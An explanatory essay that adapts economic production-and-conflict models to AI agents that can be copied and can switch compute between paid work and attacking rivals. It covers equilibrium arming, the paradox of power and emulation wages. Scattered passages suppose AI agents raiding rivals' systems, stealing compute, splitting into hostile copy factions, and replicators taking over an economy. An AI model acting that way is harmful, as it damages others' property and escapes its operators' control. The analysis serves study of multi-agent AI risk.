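# Modelling conflict among AI agents when fighters can be copied and compute can be used to produce or attack

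## The question and the parts of a conflict model

A production-and-conflict model is an economic model in which each party divides its limited resources between making goods and fighting over everyone's goods. Economists have applied such models to tribes, nations and firms, usually with labour, or labour and land, as the resource. The models can also describe AI agents, which are software systems that carry out long tasks on their own, but these agents differ from human contenders in two ways. Anyone who has a capable agent's files can start another copy at almost no cost. The agent's compute, meaning computing hardware running for a period of time, can also be used for paid work one hour and for breaking into a rival's systems the next. The question is whether a society of such agents would fight more, less or about as much as one with fixed labour.

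Writers on AI often define conflict more broadly than economists do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies the word to any outcome where another possible outcome would have left one party better off and nobody worse off. By that standard, two agents that miss a good bargain through a misunderstanding are in conflict. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) define conflict as a situation in which each party chooses costly inputs and the inputs work against one another. Opposing armies cancel part of what the other can do, as opposing lawyers and lobbyists can, whereas a second worker on a farm adds to what the first one grows.

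The economic definition suits a model better because inputs can be counted. It also covers conflicts without a battle, since two sides that arm heavily and then settle have still spent the resources. A natural measure of how much a society fights is therefore its fighting share, the fraction of all resources that goes to fighting instead of production. If fighting effort and production both double, the share stays the same.

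### The four parts

*Economics of Conflict*, a survey by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), sets out the standard model, which has four parts. To illustrate them, suppose that two sides each hold 500 of the 1,000 units of compute that exist. A side is a party that pursues one goal, whether it runs one copy or a million.

The endowment, R, is what a side can divide between production and fighting, so R = 500 for each side here. In the standard model, rivals can take what a side produces but not its endowment.

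The production rule determines how much a side produces with the resources it does not spend on fighting. In the simplest version, each unit of resources makes one unit of goods, so a side that has R units and spends G of them on fighting produces R − G. The opportunity cost of fighting is the goods those G units would have made.

The contest success function turns the two fighting efforts into chances of winning. The usual choice is the ratio form, which gives side 1 the chance

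p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

where m is decisiveness, the strength with which an advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. If side 1 spends 200 units on fighting and side 2 spends 100, side 1 wins with a chance of 0.59 when m is 0.5, 0.67 when m is 1 and 0.80 when m is 2. (Most of the literature keeps m at or below 1, which ensures that the model has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.) One way to read m is as the absence of luck. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite a proof by Jia from 2005 that the ratio form follows when a random factor multiplies each side's effort, with a higher m for less noise. Only the ratio of the efforts counts, so 200 against 100 gives the same odds as two million against one million. That is already a reason to suspect that copying by both sides at once may cancel out.

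The last part of the model is a rule for who gets the output. In the standard version, everything both sides produce goes into one pool, and the winner takes it all. Side 1 has made 300 units of goods and side 2 has made 400, so the pool holds 700. With m = 1, side 1 can expect two thirds of it, about 467, and side 2 about 233, so side 1 expects twice as much even though it produced less. If the sides care only about the average result, it makes no difference whether one wins everything or they divide the pool in those proportions, so the same formula covers open war and a settlement under threat.

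The efforts of 200 and 100 are arbitrary. Solving the model means finding the pair of efforts at which neither side would want to change its own, given the other's.

### Where the model comes from

The economist Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that people direct their efforts either to producing goods or to appropriating goods produced by others. This division is still standard, with production often called "butter" and appropriation "guns". Appropriation includes defending one's own goods.

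As far as Garfinkel and Skaperdas know, Trygve Haavelmo was the first economist to model the choice between producing goods and taking them from others, in 1954. According to the University of Oslo's *Main research areas*, his book set out to explain economic disparities between regions, and it contains early versions of several later fields. Hardly anyone took up its treatment of conflict, though isolated models followed. Hirshleifer singles out two of them in *The Dark Side of the Force*. In Bush and Mayer's 1974 model, agents steal from one another until they reach an equilibrium. Skogh and Stuart's 1982 model was apparently the first to include both offence and defence.

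A steady literature began only in the late 1980s, led by Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman, with Stergios Skaperdas and Michelle Garfinkel among the main contributors. In Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the model's balance between producing and fighting without any higher authority lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum the contenders need to survive.

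These models mostly deal with conflict between people. Raising and training a person takes about two decades, so it is reasonable to treat each side's labour as given over the length of a conflict. That is not reasonable for software, because it can be copied while the conflict is under way.

### Three things that copying can mean

Copying may reduce the compute needed for skilled effort, because once a developer has trained an agent to expert level, each further expert needs only the compute to run it. Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, writes a side's endowment as R = aE + bF, where E is productive effort, F is fighting effort, and a and b are the resources that one unit of each uses up. Suppose that a unit of skilled effort used to take 10 units of compute and now takes 5. Side 1's endowment of 500 then yields 100 units of effort instead of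 50. Both a and b fall together if copies are as good at attack as at ordinary work, but only b falls if the gain is confined to attack.

Copying may also let one side put more total effort into the contest. For example, if side 1 rents another 500 units of compute and fills them with copies of its existing agent, all working for the same goal, its endowment doubles but the contest still has two sides.

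Copying may instead add sides to the conflict. In *If Uploads Come First*, an essay on software copies of human minds, Hanson (1994) expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to "fight constantly". If side 1 runs 50 copies and each starts to pursue its own ends, the contest has 51 sides, and each copy has to arm against the other 49 as well as side 2.

Existing research covers extra contenders, but its results need care when applied to AI agents that can be copied. Hausken compares production-and-conflict models with rent-seeking models, in which the parties compete for a prize of fixed size. A newcomer to a rent-seeking contest only adds a claimant to the same prize, while a newcomer to a production-and-conflict model also produces, so there is more to share. With m = 1 and n equal agents in a single group, each agent's payoff falls in proportion to 1/n in the production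 model and to 1/n² in the fixed-prize model. But Hausken's newcomers bring their own resources, whereas a new copy of an AI agent has to run on compute that somebody already holds. With total compute fixed at 1,000 units, splitting side 1 into 50 contenders adds fighters but no productive capacity.

Arguments about copyable agents often switch between these meanings. For example, the claim that an AI system could make a million copies of itself and overwhelm its rivals is about one side's total effort. It assumes that there is enough compute for a million copies and, without argument, that the copies would all stay on one side. By itself, the claim is no reason to expect a higher fighting share.

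### Creating a copy and running one

A copy is another running instance of the same agent. Creating one means duplicating files, and running it means paying for compute for as long as it works.

Hanson drew the distinction for software copies of human minds, now called emulations or "ems" in this literature. A new emulation needs no upbringing or schooling and can start work at once. But someone has to buy it a new artificial brain and perhaps a body, possibly with a loan that the copy then works off. The population can therefore grow only as fast as factories make hardware and someone pays for it. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson calculated the total cost as the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies. From this he also predicted very low wages.

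Suppose training takes 10,000 units of compute, once, and each copy needs 5 units per period to run. With 10 copies, training and running together take 1,005 units per copy in the first period. With 1,000 copies they take 15, and with 100,000 copies 5.1. Adding copies spreads the training compute over more of them, but the total per copy never falls below 5. Side 1, with its 500 units, can run at most 100 copies at a time even if it is given the trained agent. The compute needed to run a copy is also the nearest counterpart to Hirshleifer's survival minimum, since a copy stops without it.

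Running copies takes compute, which was scarce in 2026. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated trends in the world's capacity for inference, which means running trained models rather than training them. Demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than that capacity. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes the effects on customers. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their limits faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began to close its video generator Sora while use of its coding assistant Codex surged to four million developers a week.

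Compute is scarcer for some developers than for others. Late in 2026 The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported signs that some developers had committed to more servers than they could use. The argument still holds for spare servers that someone would rent, because an owner who used them to attack would give up the rent. Only compute that nobody wants to rent can be used to attack without losing income.

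The compute each copy needs is also falling. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as it had a year earlier. A model should therefore let the compute needed to run a copy decline over time, but setting it to zero isn't justified.

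### Which assumptions have to change

Copyable fighters and compute that can switch between production and attack call into question nearly every assumption of the standard model. Changing all the assumptions at once would make it impossible to tell which change caused a result, so the analysis below starts from the standard case and changes one at a time.

| Modelling choice | Standard assumption | Why AI agents strain it |
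|---|---|---|
| 1. Solve the model with fixed endowments | Each side has a given R for a single period | No strain yet; this is the baseline |
| 2. Replace labour with compute and copies | Effort comes from a given stock of labour | Copies cost little to create, but each needs compute |
| 3. Set how freely compute moves into attack | Resources are fungible: they switch between uses without loss or delay | Hardware owners may watch for misuse, and work and attack may call for different skills |
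| 4. Decide whether copies form one side or many | Each contender acts as a unit | Copies may share a goal or drift apart |
| 5. Estimate what extra copies add to the odds | The ratio form holds, with m at or below 1 | A thousand identical attackers may all fail in the same way |
| 6. Add defence and secure property | Rivals can take all output and no endowment, and one kind of effort serves for attack and defence | Intruders can steal compute itself, while good security may put some output out of reach |
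| 7. Let the number of copies change | Endowments stay constant | Earnings and loot pay for more compute, which runs more copies |

The fifth choice has the least support from data. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimate of any contest success function. The sixth choice introduces the secure share, s, which is the fraction of a side's output that rivals cannot take. The standard model in effect sets s to zero.

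Little published work models conflict among agents that can be copied and can use their compute either to produce or to attack, though some comes close. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulations would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property in processor time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if processor time were easy to steal. Their conclusion depends on whether the endowment is secure, which the standard model assumes. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI makes either consumer goods or more of itself. If buyers cannot reliably tell fast-replicating machines from well-behaved ones, the replicators take over through the price system, without any raiding, and human consumption falls to zero.

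Two papers do include attack. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) applies a contest formula to AI in cybersecurity, but its central ratio compares a unit of investment in attack with a unit of investment in defence, and neither with production. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports a simulation in which agents produce and can attack their neighbours to capture productive capacity. Some agents run on language models and others follow fixed rules. A rule-following agent scores each neighbour by the capacity it could capture minus the neighbour's force, then attacks its chosen target with a preset probability. The experimenters therefore set these agents' aggressiveness in advance, whereas a production-and-conflict model is solved to find the level of fighting.

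Several results in the later steps therefore have no published source. They are derived from stated assumptions, and each is labelled "derived here".

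## Solving the model with fixed endowments

The fighting efforts in the earlier illustration, 200 units for side 1 and 100 for side 2, would not last. If side 1 spends 200, side 2 does best to spend 247, which raises its expected income from 233 to 306. Side 1 would then want to change its own effort. A solution to the model is a pair of efforts that neither side would want to change given the other's, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

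### From one side's choice to the equilibrium

Let Y stand for the pool of total output, R₁ + R₂ − G₁ − G₂. Side 1's expected income is then p₁Y.

Moving one more small unit of resources into fighting changes that income in two ways. Side 1's chance of winning rises by m p₁ p₂ / G₁ (the derivative of the ratio form), and the increase applies to the whole pool. The pool also shrinks by one unit, of which side 1 would have expected the fraction p₁. At the best choice of G₁, the gain equals the loss:

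(m p₁ p₂ / G₁) × Y = p₁

This equation is the first-order condition. Cancelling p₁ and rearranging gives G₁ = m p₂ Y, and the same steps for side 2 give G₂ = m p₁ Y. Dividing one by the other gives G₁/G₂ = p₂/p₁, and under the ratio form p₂/p₁ is (G₂/G₁)ᵐ. If side 1 fought harder than side 2, the left-hand ratio would be above 1 and the right-hand one below it, so the two efforts must be equal. Each side then wins with a chance of one half, and G = mY/2. With equal endowments Y is 2(R − G), so G = m(R − G), which solves to

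G = mR / (m + 1)

Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive this formula for two identical sides. It changes if there are more than two sides or if the contest formula is not the ratio form.

In the running case, R = 500 and m = 1, so each side spends 250 units on fighting. Together they make 500 units of goods, and each expects 250. Neither side can gain by changing its spending alone. If side 1 raised its fighting spending to 260, it would expect 51% of a pool of 490, and if it cut it to 240, it would expect 49% of a pool of 510. Both come to slightly less than 250.

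The fighting share is m/(m + 1), which is one half here. It would be one third if m were 0.5, because extra effort would then improve the odds by less. The share does not depend on R, so doubling both endowments does not change it.

### Why neither side can safely disarm

If neither side armed, each could keep the 500 units it made, twice what it expects in equilibrium. But if side 2 has no weapons, side 1 can spend a single unit on fighting, win for certain and take the whole pool of 999. Side 2 would anticipate this and arm. Its best reply to 1 unit is about 31, side 1's best reply to 31 is 144, and the next replies are 236 and then 250, where the escalation stops (derived here).

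Partial disarmament fails too. If one side cut its effort from 250 to 100 while its rival stayed at 250, the pool would grow to 650, but that side's chance of winning would fall to 0.29 and its expected payoff to 186. Both sides would gain from a treaty, but the model includes no authority that could enforce one, so a side's promises are credible only if it can back them with its own weapons.

### Unequal endowments and the paradox of power

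If side 1 has 600 units of compute and side 2 has 400, both sides still put 250 units into fighting and expect to end up with 250. The proof that their efforts are equal doesn't depend on the size of either endowment, and only the total endowment affects the size of the pool. Side 1 puts all of its extra 200 units into production, and half of what they produce goes to side 2.

Jack Hirshleifer named this tendency the paradox of power in 1991. In its strong form the two sides end up with equal incomes, and in its weak form the gap in incomes is narrower than the gap in endowments. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith explain in *The Paradox of Power* that a poorer contender has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into conflict. Here, side 2 devotes 62.5% of its compute to fighting and side 1 about 42%.

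Equality holds only while the poorer side's endowment is large enough to cover the effort. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that it has to exceed m/(m + 2) of the richer side's, which is a third when m = 1. Below that point the poorer side puts its whole endowment into fighting and would put in more if it could. The table shows how the running case changes as side 1 holds more of the compute; the last two rows are derived here.

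| Endowments (side 1 / side 2) | Fighting effort | Total output | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 | 250 / 250 | 500 | 250 / 250 |
| 600 / 400 | 250 / 250 | 500 | 250 / 250 |
| 750 / 250 | 250 / 250 | 500 | 250 / 250 |
| 800 / 200 | 247 / 200 | 553 | 306 / 247 |
| 900 / 100 | 216 / 100 | 684 | 468 / 216 |

With nine times side 2's compute, side 1 expects only about twice side 2's income. The share of all resources spent on fighting also falls once the inequality is large enough, from half to just under a third in the last row, because the poorer side has little to fight with and the richer side needs less to hold it off.

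The paradox has some experimental support. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested Hirshleifer's version of the model in 24 experiments with 279 people. Pairs of subjects divided their endowments between producing income and contending for it. Their choices were much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to the cooperative outcome that would have earned the pair the most. They drifted somewhat towards cooperation, more so when the same partners met repeatedly, and the experimenters interpreted this as people learning to cooperate. Under some contest rules, the gap between rich and poor partners narrowed as predicted. According to Durham and colleagues, the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

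The strong form of the paradox assumes that the sides care only about average income, not risk, and that their products are interchangeable. If either assumption fails, Garfinkel and Skaperdas report, the side with the larger endowment generally has the better odds. Even then, a side's share of compute is a poor guide to its share of income when rivals can take output, but the paradox doesn't prove that a large holding of compute brings no power.

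### Why the less productive side tends to win

So far a unit of compute has made the same amount of goods on either side. Suppose instead that side i makes βᵢ units of goods from each unit of compute. A unit that side 1 moves into fighting now costs the pool β₁, so the first-order condition becomes β₁G₁ = m p₂ Y. Combining it with side 2's condition gives

G₂/G₁ = (β₁/β₂)^(1/(m+1))

The side with the lower β fights harder because it gives up less output for each unit of compute it puts into fighting. Suppose again that each side has 500 units and m = 1, but side 2's compute produces only a quarter as much as side 1's. If property were secure, side 1 would earn 500 and side 2 would earn 125. In the contest, side 2 puts 417 units into fighting and side 1 puts in 208, so side 2 wins with probability two thirds. Fighting takes up 62.5% of all compute and total output is 312.5, of which side 2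 expects 208 and side 1 expects 104.

The ranking of incomes has reversed, but side 2 would still be better off with more productive compute, since it expected 250 when its compute was as good as its rival's. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, connects the result with the many cases in which poor tribal federations conquered richer settled states, a pattern on which the historian Ibn Khaldun based a theory of history. Skaperdas also warns against taking the result literally, because under more general production rules the less productive side need not come out ahead, although a gain in productivity still tends to reduce a side's power.

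For AI agents, β corresponds to what a unit of compute earns in lawful work. That can be low for reasons unrelated to skill. For instance, an agent running on stolen servers may be unable to sign contracts or receive payments, so it gives up almost nothing by turning to theft. But an agent that earns little because it is incompetent is probably a poor attacker too. If side 2's compute were a quarter as good at both work and fighting, side 2 would in effect hold 125 units against 500, and its chance of winning would drop from 67% to about 45% (derived here). A claim that low-earning agents are dangerous therefore needs evidence that they can fight better than they can work.

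The fighting share depends only on relative earnings, so growth that raises everyone's earnings in proportion does not reduce it. If AI made everyone's compute ten times as productive, each side would give up ten times as much by fighting, but the pool would also be ten times as large, so the fighting share would stay the same.

Raising the earnings of the less productive side does help. In the example, bringing side 2's productivity up to side 1's would raise side 1's income from 104 to 250, so side 1 would gain even if it paid much of the cost. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a model by Grossman with the same logic, in which property owners are better off paying for a wage subsidy that draws workers away from theft, if the subsidy is cheap enough to administer.

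### Arming without attacking

The results so far do not require anyone to attack. Two sides that expect to bargain will still arm first, because weapons also improve a side's bargaining position.

Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of all output. After each side spends 250 units on arms, 500 units of goods remain. Fighting over them would leave 400 for the winner, so each side expects 200. If they instead share the 500 units in proportion to their odds of winning, each gets 250. They therefore settle, but they still arm as much as they would for a war. Destruction would reduce the value of what an extra weapon can win and the value of the output given up to make it by the same proportion, so the best choice stays at 250.

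Other ways of sharing lead to less arming. Under what Garfinkel and Skaperdas call the split-the-surplus rule, each side receives what it could have expected from fighting plus half of what peace saves. If a fraction φ of output would survive a conflict, the equilibrium effort of equal sides is

G = φmR / (φm + 1)

With φ = 0.8, each side puts 222 units into arms and receives 278. With φ = 0.5, the figures are 167 and 333, so each side arms less and receives more when the threatened conflict is more destructive. When φ is 0.8, the two sides together withhold 444 of their 1,000 units from production even though neither attacks, so a count of attacks would show no conflict.

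Settlement can even increase arming. In Skaperdas's example, two sides compete for a resource of fixed size, and if they settle, they divide it according to their odds of winning a war. Suppose the resource is 1,000 units and war would destroy a fifth of it. Each side then produces 200 units of arms if it expects to fight and 250 if it expects to settle, because settling leaves more to divide. Both sides are still better off settling, even with the extra arms.

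If the two sides agreed to divide everything equally, whatever weapons they held, neither would have a reason to arm for the bargaining, but either could secretly arm with a few units and attack its unarmed rival. The attacker would take whatever survived the fighting, which is worth more than half of the prize unless war destroys at least half. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, a sharing rule therefore has to give relative arms some weight to be safe from attack. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the smallest safe weight is 0.2, and in a contest over 1,000 units each side then arms with 50. The customs by which agents settle disputes could therefore change the fighting share a great deal, even if their weapons and compute stayed the same.

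### Why sides fight anyway

If settling is better than fighting, we need to explain why wars happen. A common explanation is that each side knows its own strength better than its rival does. Each also has a reason to exaggerate that strength, so its claims alone are not very convincing, and fighting can be a wasteful way to prove them.

Wars can also start when both sides know everything, if victory has lasting effects and nobody can make a binding promise about future arms. Skaperdas gives an example with two periods. In each, there are 100 units of goods and each side has to spend 20 on arms. If they settle, each side gets 50 and keeps 30 after arms. War destroys 20 units and gives each side an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each expects 40, or 20 after arms. The loser is gone by the second period, and the winner gets all 100 units without needing arms, so before the war each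 side expects 50 from that period. If a unit received in the second period is worth δ today, settling is worth 30 + 30δ and war is worth 20 + 50δ, so war is better whenever δ is above one half.

Patience thus makes war more attractive here, contrary to the common idea that people who expect to meet again have more reason to cooperate. Garfinkel and Skaperdas work out a similar case in which the damage carries over into the second period. When the sides are fully patient and m = 1, both prefer war if it would destroy less than a fifth of the prize.

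Whether this argument applies to AI agents depends on what it takes to remove one permanently. A defeated side may have hidden backups of its files, but a backup cannot fight without hardware to run on. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the argument still holds if the loser survives with few enough resources. A war that took most of the loser's compute would therefore have much the same effect as one that destroyed every copy.

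Lasting advantages can also reverse the pattern in the table above, where fighting declined as the sides became more unequal. In the model in *Fighting Against the Odds*, whoever holds power has an extra edge in the next struggle, as a government does when it controls the army. Winning one struggle therefore helps a side win the next, and fighting may intensify as the sides become more unequal.

### What conflict costs in practice

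Skaperdas and Vaidya collected estimates of the cost of real conflicts and compared them with deadweight costs, the value lost when a tax or tariff discourages worthwhile work or trade. Estimated deadweight costs range from 0.5% to 2.48% of GDP for taxes and from 0.01% to 0.2% for trade restrictions.

World military spending in 2023 was over $2 trillion, or about 2.3% of world GDP. Stiglitz and Bilmes put the cost of the Iraq and Afghanistan wars to the United States alone at between $4 trillion and $6 trillion, which Skaperdas and Vaidya convert into a permanent yearly loss of 1.25% to 2% of US GDP. Losses are much larger where the fighting takes place. Benmelech and Monteiro studied 115 conflicts over 75 years and found that countries at war lost a cumulative 13% of GDP over the ten years after the fighting began, and 20% if it was a civil war. Blomberg and Hess estimated the average welfare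 cost of conflict across a large sample of countries at 8% of consumption, rising to about half in many poor ones. For organised crime, Pinotti found that a surge of mafia activity in two regions of southern Italy reduced GDP per person by 16%.

Skaperdas and Vaidya conclude from such figures that conflict costs far exceed deadweight costs "by any measure". That is too strong, because world military spending alone is no larger than the highest estimate of the deadweight costs of taxes. In an earlier version of the paper, they called the costs of conflict "comparable to or exceeding" deadweight losses, which the evidence supports better. The stronger claim depends on adding war damage, crime and lost investment to military spending. One of their figures for non-violent conflict, Antioch's estimate that persuasion made up as much as 30% of US GDP in 2012, is harder to use because some persuasion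 also gives people useful information.

None of these numbers measures the fighting share directly, since most of them count damage and lost growth rather than resources spent on fighting. Military spending comes closest, but 2.3% is far below the 50% of the running case. For m/(m + 1) to equal 2.3%, m would have to be about 0.024, and a side that outspent its rival ten to one would then win only 51% of the time (derived here). Hardly any real war can be that insensitive to effort. More likely, the gap arises because laws, police and custom put most of what people produce beyond the reach of rivals, while in the standard model rivals can take everything.

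## Replacing labour with compute and copies

So far, the model has given each side a fixed 500 units of compute for free. Developers pay for compute, and they can run more copies whenever the extra copies earn more than their compute costs. The model therefore needs a price of compute, which determines how much compute a side can afford and what it gives up when it assigns a copy to fight. The link between this price and a copy's earnings comes from an argument about wages that Hanson first made for emulations.

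### Why earnings fall towards running cost

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who learns that someone would pay for a copy of her. The copy would start with none of her possessions and live on its own wages. She agrees if those wages would make its life worth living, even after it repays a loan for its hardware. The same reasoning supports making more copies as long as wages stay above the lowest income she would accept. A few such lawyers are enough to bring the whole profession's wages down to about that income, provided there are too many of them to agree to stop. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs, even though more lawyers are working than before. If no emulation knew a trade yet, copies would borrow money to learn it, provided the wages also covered the training.

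Suppose buyers spend 2,000 units of goods per period on one kind of work, however many copies do it, and each copy costs 5 units per period to run. With 100 copies, each earns 20 units, so adding another is profitable. Copying stops at 400 copies, when each earns only the 5 units it costs to run.

Hanson returned to the argument in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. In a passage that Econlib reprints, he puts the wages of brain emulations ("ems") near "the full cost of the computer hardware needed to run em brains". He assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing. Talent would then earn little premium beyond the cost of training, because the best lawyer is as easy to copy as any other. By the same logic, an expert attacker would cost no more to run than a mediocre one that needed the same compute.

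Hardware costs more than the electricity it uses. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a growth model first circulated in 1998, Hanson calculates that for an investor to buy a computer, it has to earn the interest on its price plus the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper. If a machine costs 100, interest is 5% a year and hardware prices halve every two years, it has to earn about 40 a year. In the model, wages rise with output per person while machines that can replace workers are too expensive to build. Once investors build them, these machines have to earn the same return as any other computer, which ties wages to the price of hardware. The one exception Hanson allows is that human wages can still rise with the economy if people place a special value on services from real humans, but this doesn't raise the wages of copies.

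### What the critics dispute

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, criticised much of the book but accepted its wage argument. He disagreed with Hanson about who would decide to make copies. Caplan (2016) argued that most emulations would in effect be slaves. Most people would not see them as human, so the law would not protect them, and their owners would choose docile minds to copy. Owners could also run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives to find out how much a mind could do, then demand that performance from every other copy. In a review for Econlib (2016), Caplan expected the typical emulation to be a humble workaholic with almost no personal life.

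Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that most people in history have not been slaves, even where competition was strong. He wrote that threats of pain seem to motivate only routine physical work. He added in Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan* that fast population growth would push wages down no matter how docile the copies were.

Hanson is right about wages, because an owner makes another copy whenever its work brings in more than its hardware costs. Ownership also removes one reason for copying to stop early, since the lawyer might insist on a comfortable income, while an owner only needs to cover the copy's upkeep. AI agents that a company runs for profit fit Caplan's description better than Hanson's, and the wage argument applies to them with fewer assumptions.

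Caplan's objection about bottlenecks matters more for a conflict model. Hanson expected an economy of emulations to double every month. Caplan replied that zoning, regulation and shortages of natural resources would stop it from growing nearly that fast. Hanson pointed out that earlier obstacles had not prevented the jumps from foraging to farming to industry. The effect on wages depends on what is in short supply, whoever is right about growth.

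If hardware is the bottleneck, a copy's earnings still equal its running cost, but at a higher level. Suppose the hardware in the example can run only 100 copies. Each copy can earn 20, so developers will bid up to 20 for the compute that runs one. This raises the cost of running a fighter from 5 to 20, and the hardware owners collect the extra 15 that competition from more copies would otherwise have eliminated.

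When AI adds labour, shortages of other inputs can push wages down. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as technology that can substitute for human workers in every task. It uses a common formula for output, Y = ALᵃKᵇ, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and A is the level of technology. The wage is what one more worker adds, aALᵃ⁻¹Kᵇ. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the wage falls by about 60% if AI multiplies labour by ten and capital stays the same, but does not change if capital also grows tenfold. If land accounts for part of output and b is only 0.3, the wage falls by about a fifth even when labour and capital both grow tenfold. Barnett concludes that better technology could keep wages up for many years, but that scarce land and energy would eventually push them down to the energy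 cost of running an AI. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less gloomy result from a formal model in which compute grows without limit. Human wages converge to the value of the compute needed to do the same work, or to less in jobs not worth automating. Since compute has other valuable uses, these wages need not be low, and on average they exceed the wages people earned before AGI. Labour's share of total income still falls towards zero, because compute keeps growing relative to the number of people.

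Hanson, Barnett and Restrepo disagree about how far wages will fall, and in Restrepo's model average wages do not fall. But all three agree that the cost of running a machine that can do the same work limits what a worker can earn, and the conflict model needs only this limit.

### What a fighter costs

A side that wants another fighter can take a copy off paid work and lose its earnings, or start a new copy and pay for its compute. If copying continues until one more copy would earn only the price of its compute, the two costs are equal, so a fighter's opportunity cost is the price of its compute.

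A fighter can cost only the rent on its compute even if working copies earn much more than they cost. Hanson suggests that a family of copies might restrict its own numbers to keep its prices up, partly to recover the cost of its training. Suppose a family keeps 100 copies at work so that each earns 20, while compute for another copy rents for 5. The family can rent that compute for a fighter and keep all 100 workers in their jobs, so the fighter costs 5. A fighter has to replace a worker, and so costs 20, only if the family cannot get more compute.

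Governments might also limit copying. In a 2006 email debate with Hanson, the bioethicist James Hughes called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" and favoured redistribution and strong regulation to slow the change. Hanson answered that pay could stay far above the cost of making copies only if governments prevented the vast majority of possible copies from existing. Such a limit would restrain conflict only if it also covered fighters. Otherwise it would raise the earnings of licensed workers, while anyone who evaded it could still run fighters for the price of compute.

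The opportunity cost of using human soldiers also includes the risk to their lives. A commander who has backed up a copy risks only its hardware and whatever it has learned since the last backup. If an enemy stops the copy but leaves the hardware intact, the commander can restart it for little more than the compute it uses.

### A budget in place of an endowment

Suppose now that each side has a budget B to spend on compute, at a price c per unit. Its endowment is then R = B/c, and the equilibrium fighting effort from the standard model becomes

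G = mB / ((m + 1)c)

The remaining B/((m + 1)c) goes to production. The price appears in the same way in both expressions, so halving it doubles both fighting and production, and the fighting share remains m/(m + 1). The table shows the result for two sides with budgets of 500 each, m = 1 and 5 units of compute per copy.

| Price of a unit of compute | Units per side | Copies fighting, per side | Output per side | Fighting share |
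|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 50 | 250 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 500 | 2,500 | 1/2 |

Cutting the compute each copy needs has the same effect as a lower price if the saving applies to both work and fighting. If it applies only to fighting, the number of fighters grows but the total compute they use stays the same, because the gains on both sides cancel out.

Hanson came close to this conclusion in 1994. He saw no clear military implications of emulation beyond the dangers of a fast transition, and described cheap soldiers as "the standard upload trend toward cheaper labor translated into the military domain". He added that cheaper soldiers gave little indication of whether attack or defence would be more expensive.

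The share of total compute used for fighting also stays the same if compute gets cheaper for only one side, unless the gap between the sides becomes too large. If the price halves for side 1 alone, side 1 can afford 1,000 units and side 2 still has 500. Each side puts 375 units into fighting and expects an income of 375 instead of 250. This is another case of the paradox of power (derived here).

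A similar cancellation appears in research on civil wars. *Economic shocks and civil war* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2009) examines the common idea that poor countries have more civil wars because people there give up little by fighting. In the paper's formal model, this does not explain why poor countries are more prone to war than rich ones, because where people earn little, there is also less to take. Low opportunity cost better explains why wars break out after a sudden loss of income, when people temporarily give up less by fighting but the prize may keep its value.

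The neutrality of the compute price depends on the ratio form, in which only relative effort counts. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a logistic form, in which the odds depend on the difference between the two efforts:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G₂ − G₁)))

Here k measures how much each extra unit of effort matters, however large the forces already are. With equal sides, solving the model as before gives a total output of 2/k, whatever the endowments (derived here). If k is 0.004 and each side has 500 units, output is 500 and the fighting share is one half, as in the running case. If cheaper compute then doubles each side's endowment to 1,000 units, output stays at 500, all of the extra compute goes into fighting, and the fighting share rises to three quarters. Anyone who claims that cheaper compute leaves the balance between work and fighting unchanged must therefore also defend the ratio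 form.

### When one side has better fighters

Cheaper compute can help both sides equally, but a better attack agent may belong to only one of them. Skaperdas and Vaidya allow for such an advantage by giving each side's effort a weight, ψ for one side and 1 − ψ for the other. They interpret a ψ above one half as better military technology or favourable geography. If side 1's fighters are four times as effective as side 2's, ψ is 0.8, and with m = 1 side 1's chance of winning is

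p₁ = 4G₁ / (4G₁ + G₂)

The first-order conditions are the same as before, so G₁/G₂ still equals p₂/p₁. The contest formula makes p₂/p₁ equal to G₂/(4G₁), so G₂ = 2G₁. Adding the two conditions shows that total fighting equals total output, so fighting takes 500 of the 1,000 units. Side 1 therefore puts 167 units into fighting and side 2 puts in 333 (derived here).

Side 1 would win 80% of the time if both sides put the same amount into fighting, but side 2 puts in twice as much, so side 1 wins only two thirds of the time. Side 1's expected income is 333 and side 2's is 167, compared with 250 each when their fighters were equally good. Side 1's advantage changes how the output is divided, but total fighting stays at 500.

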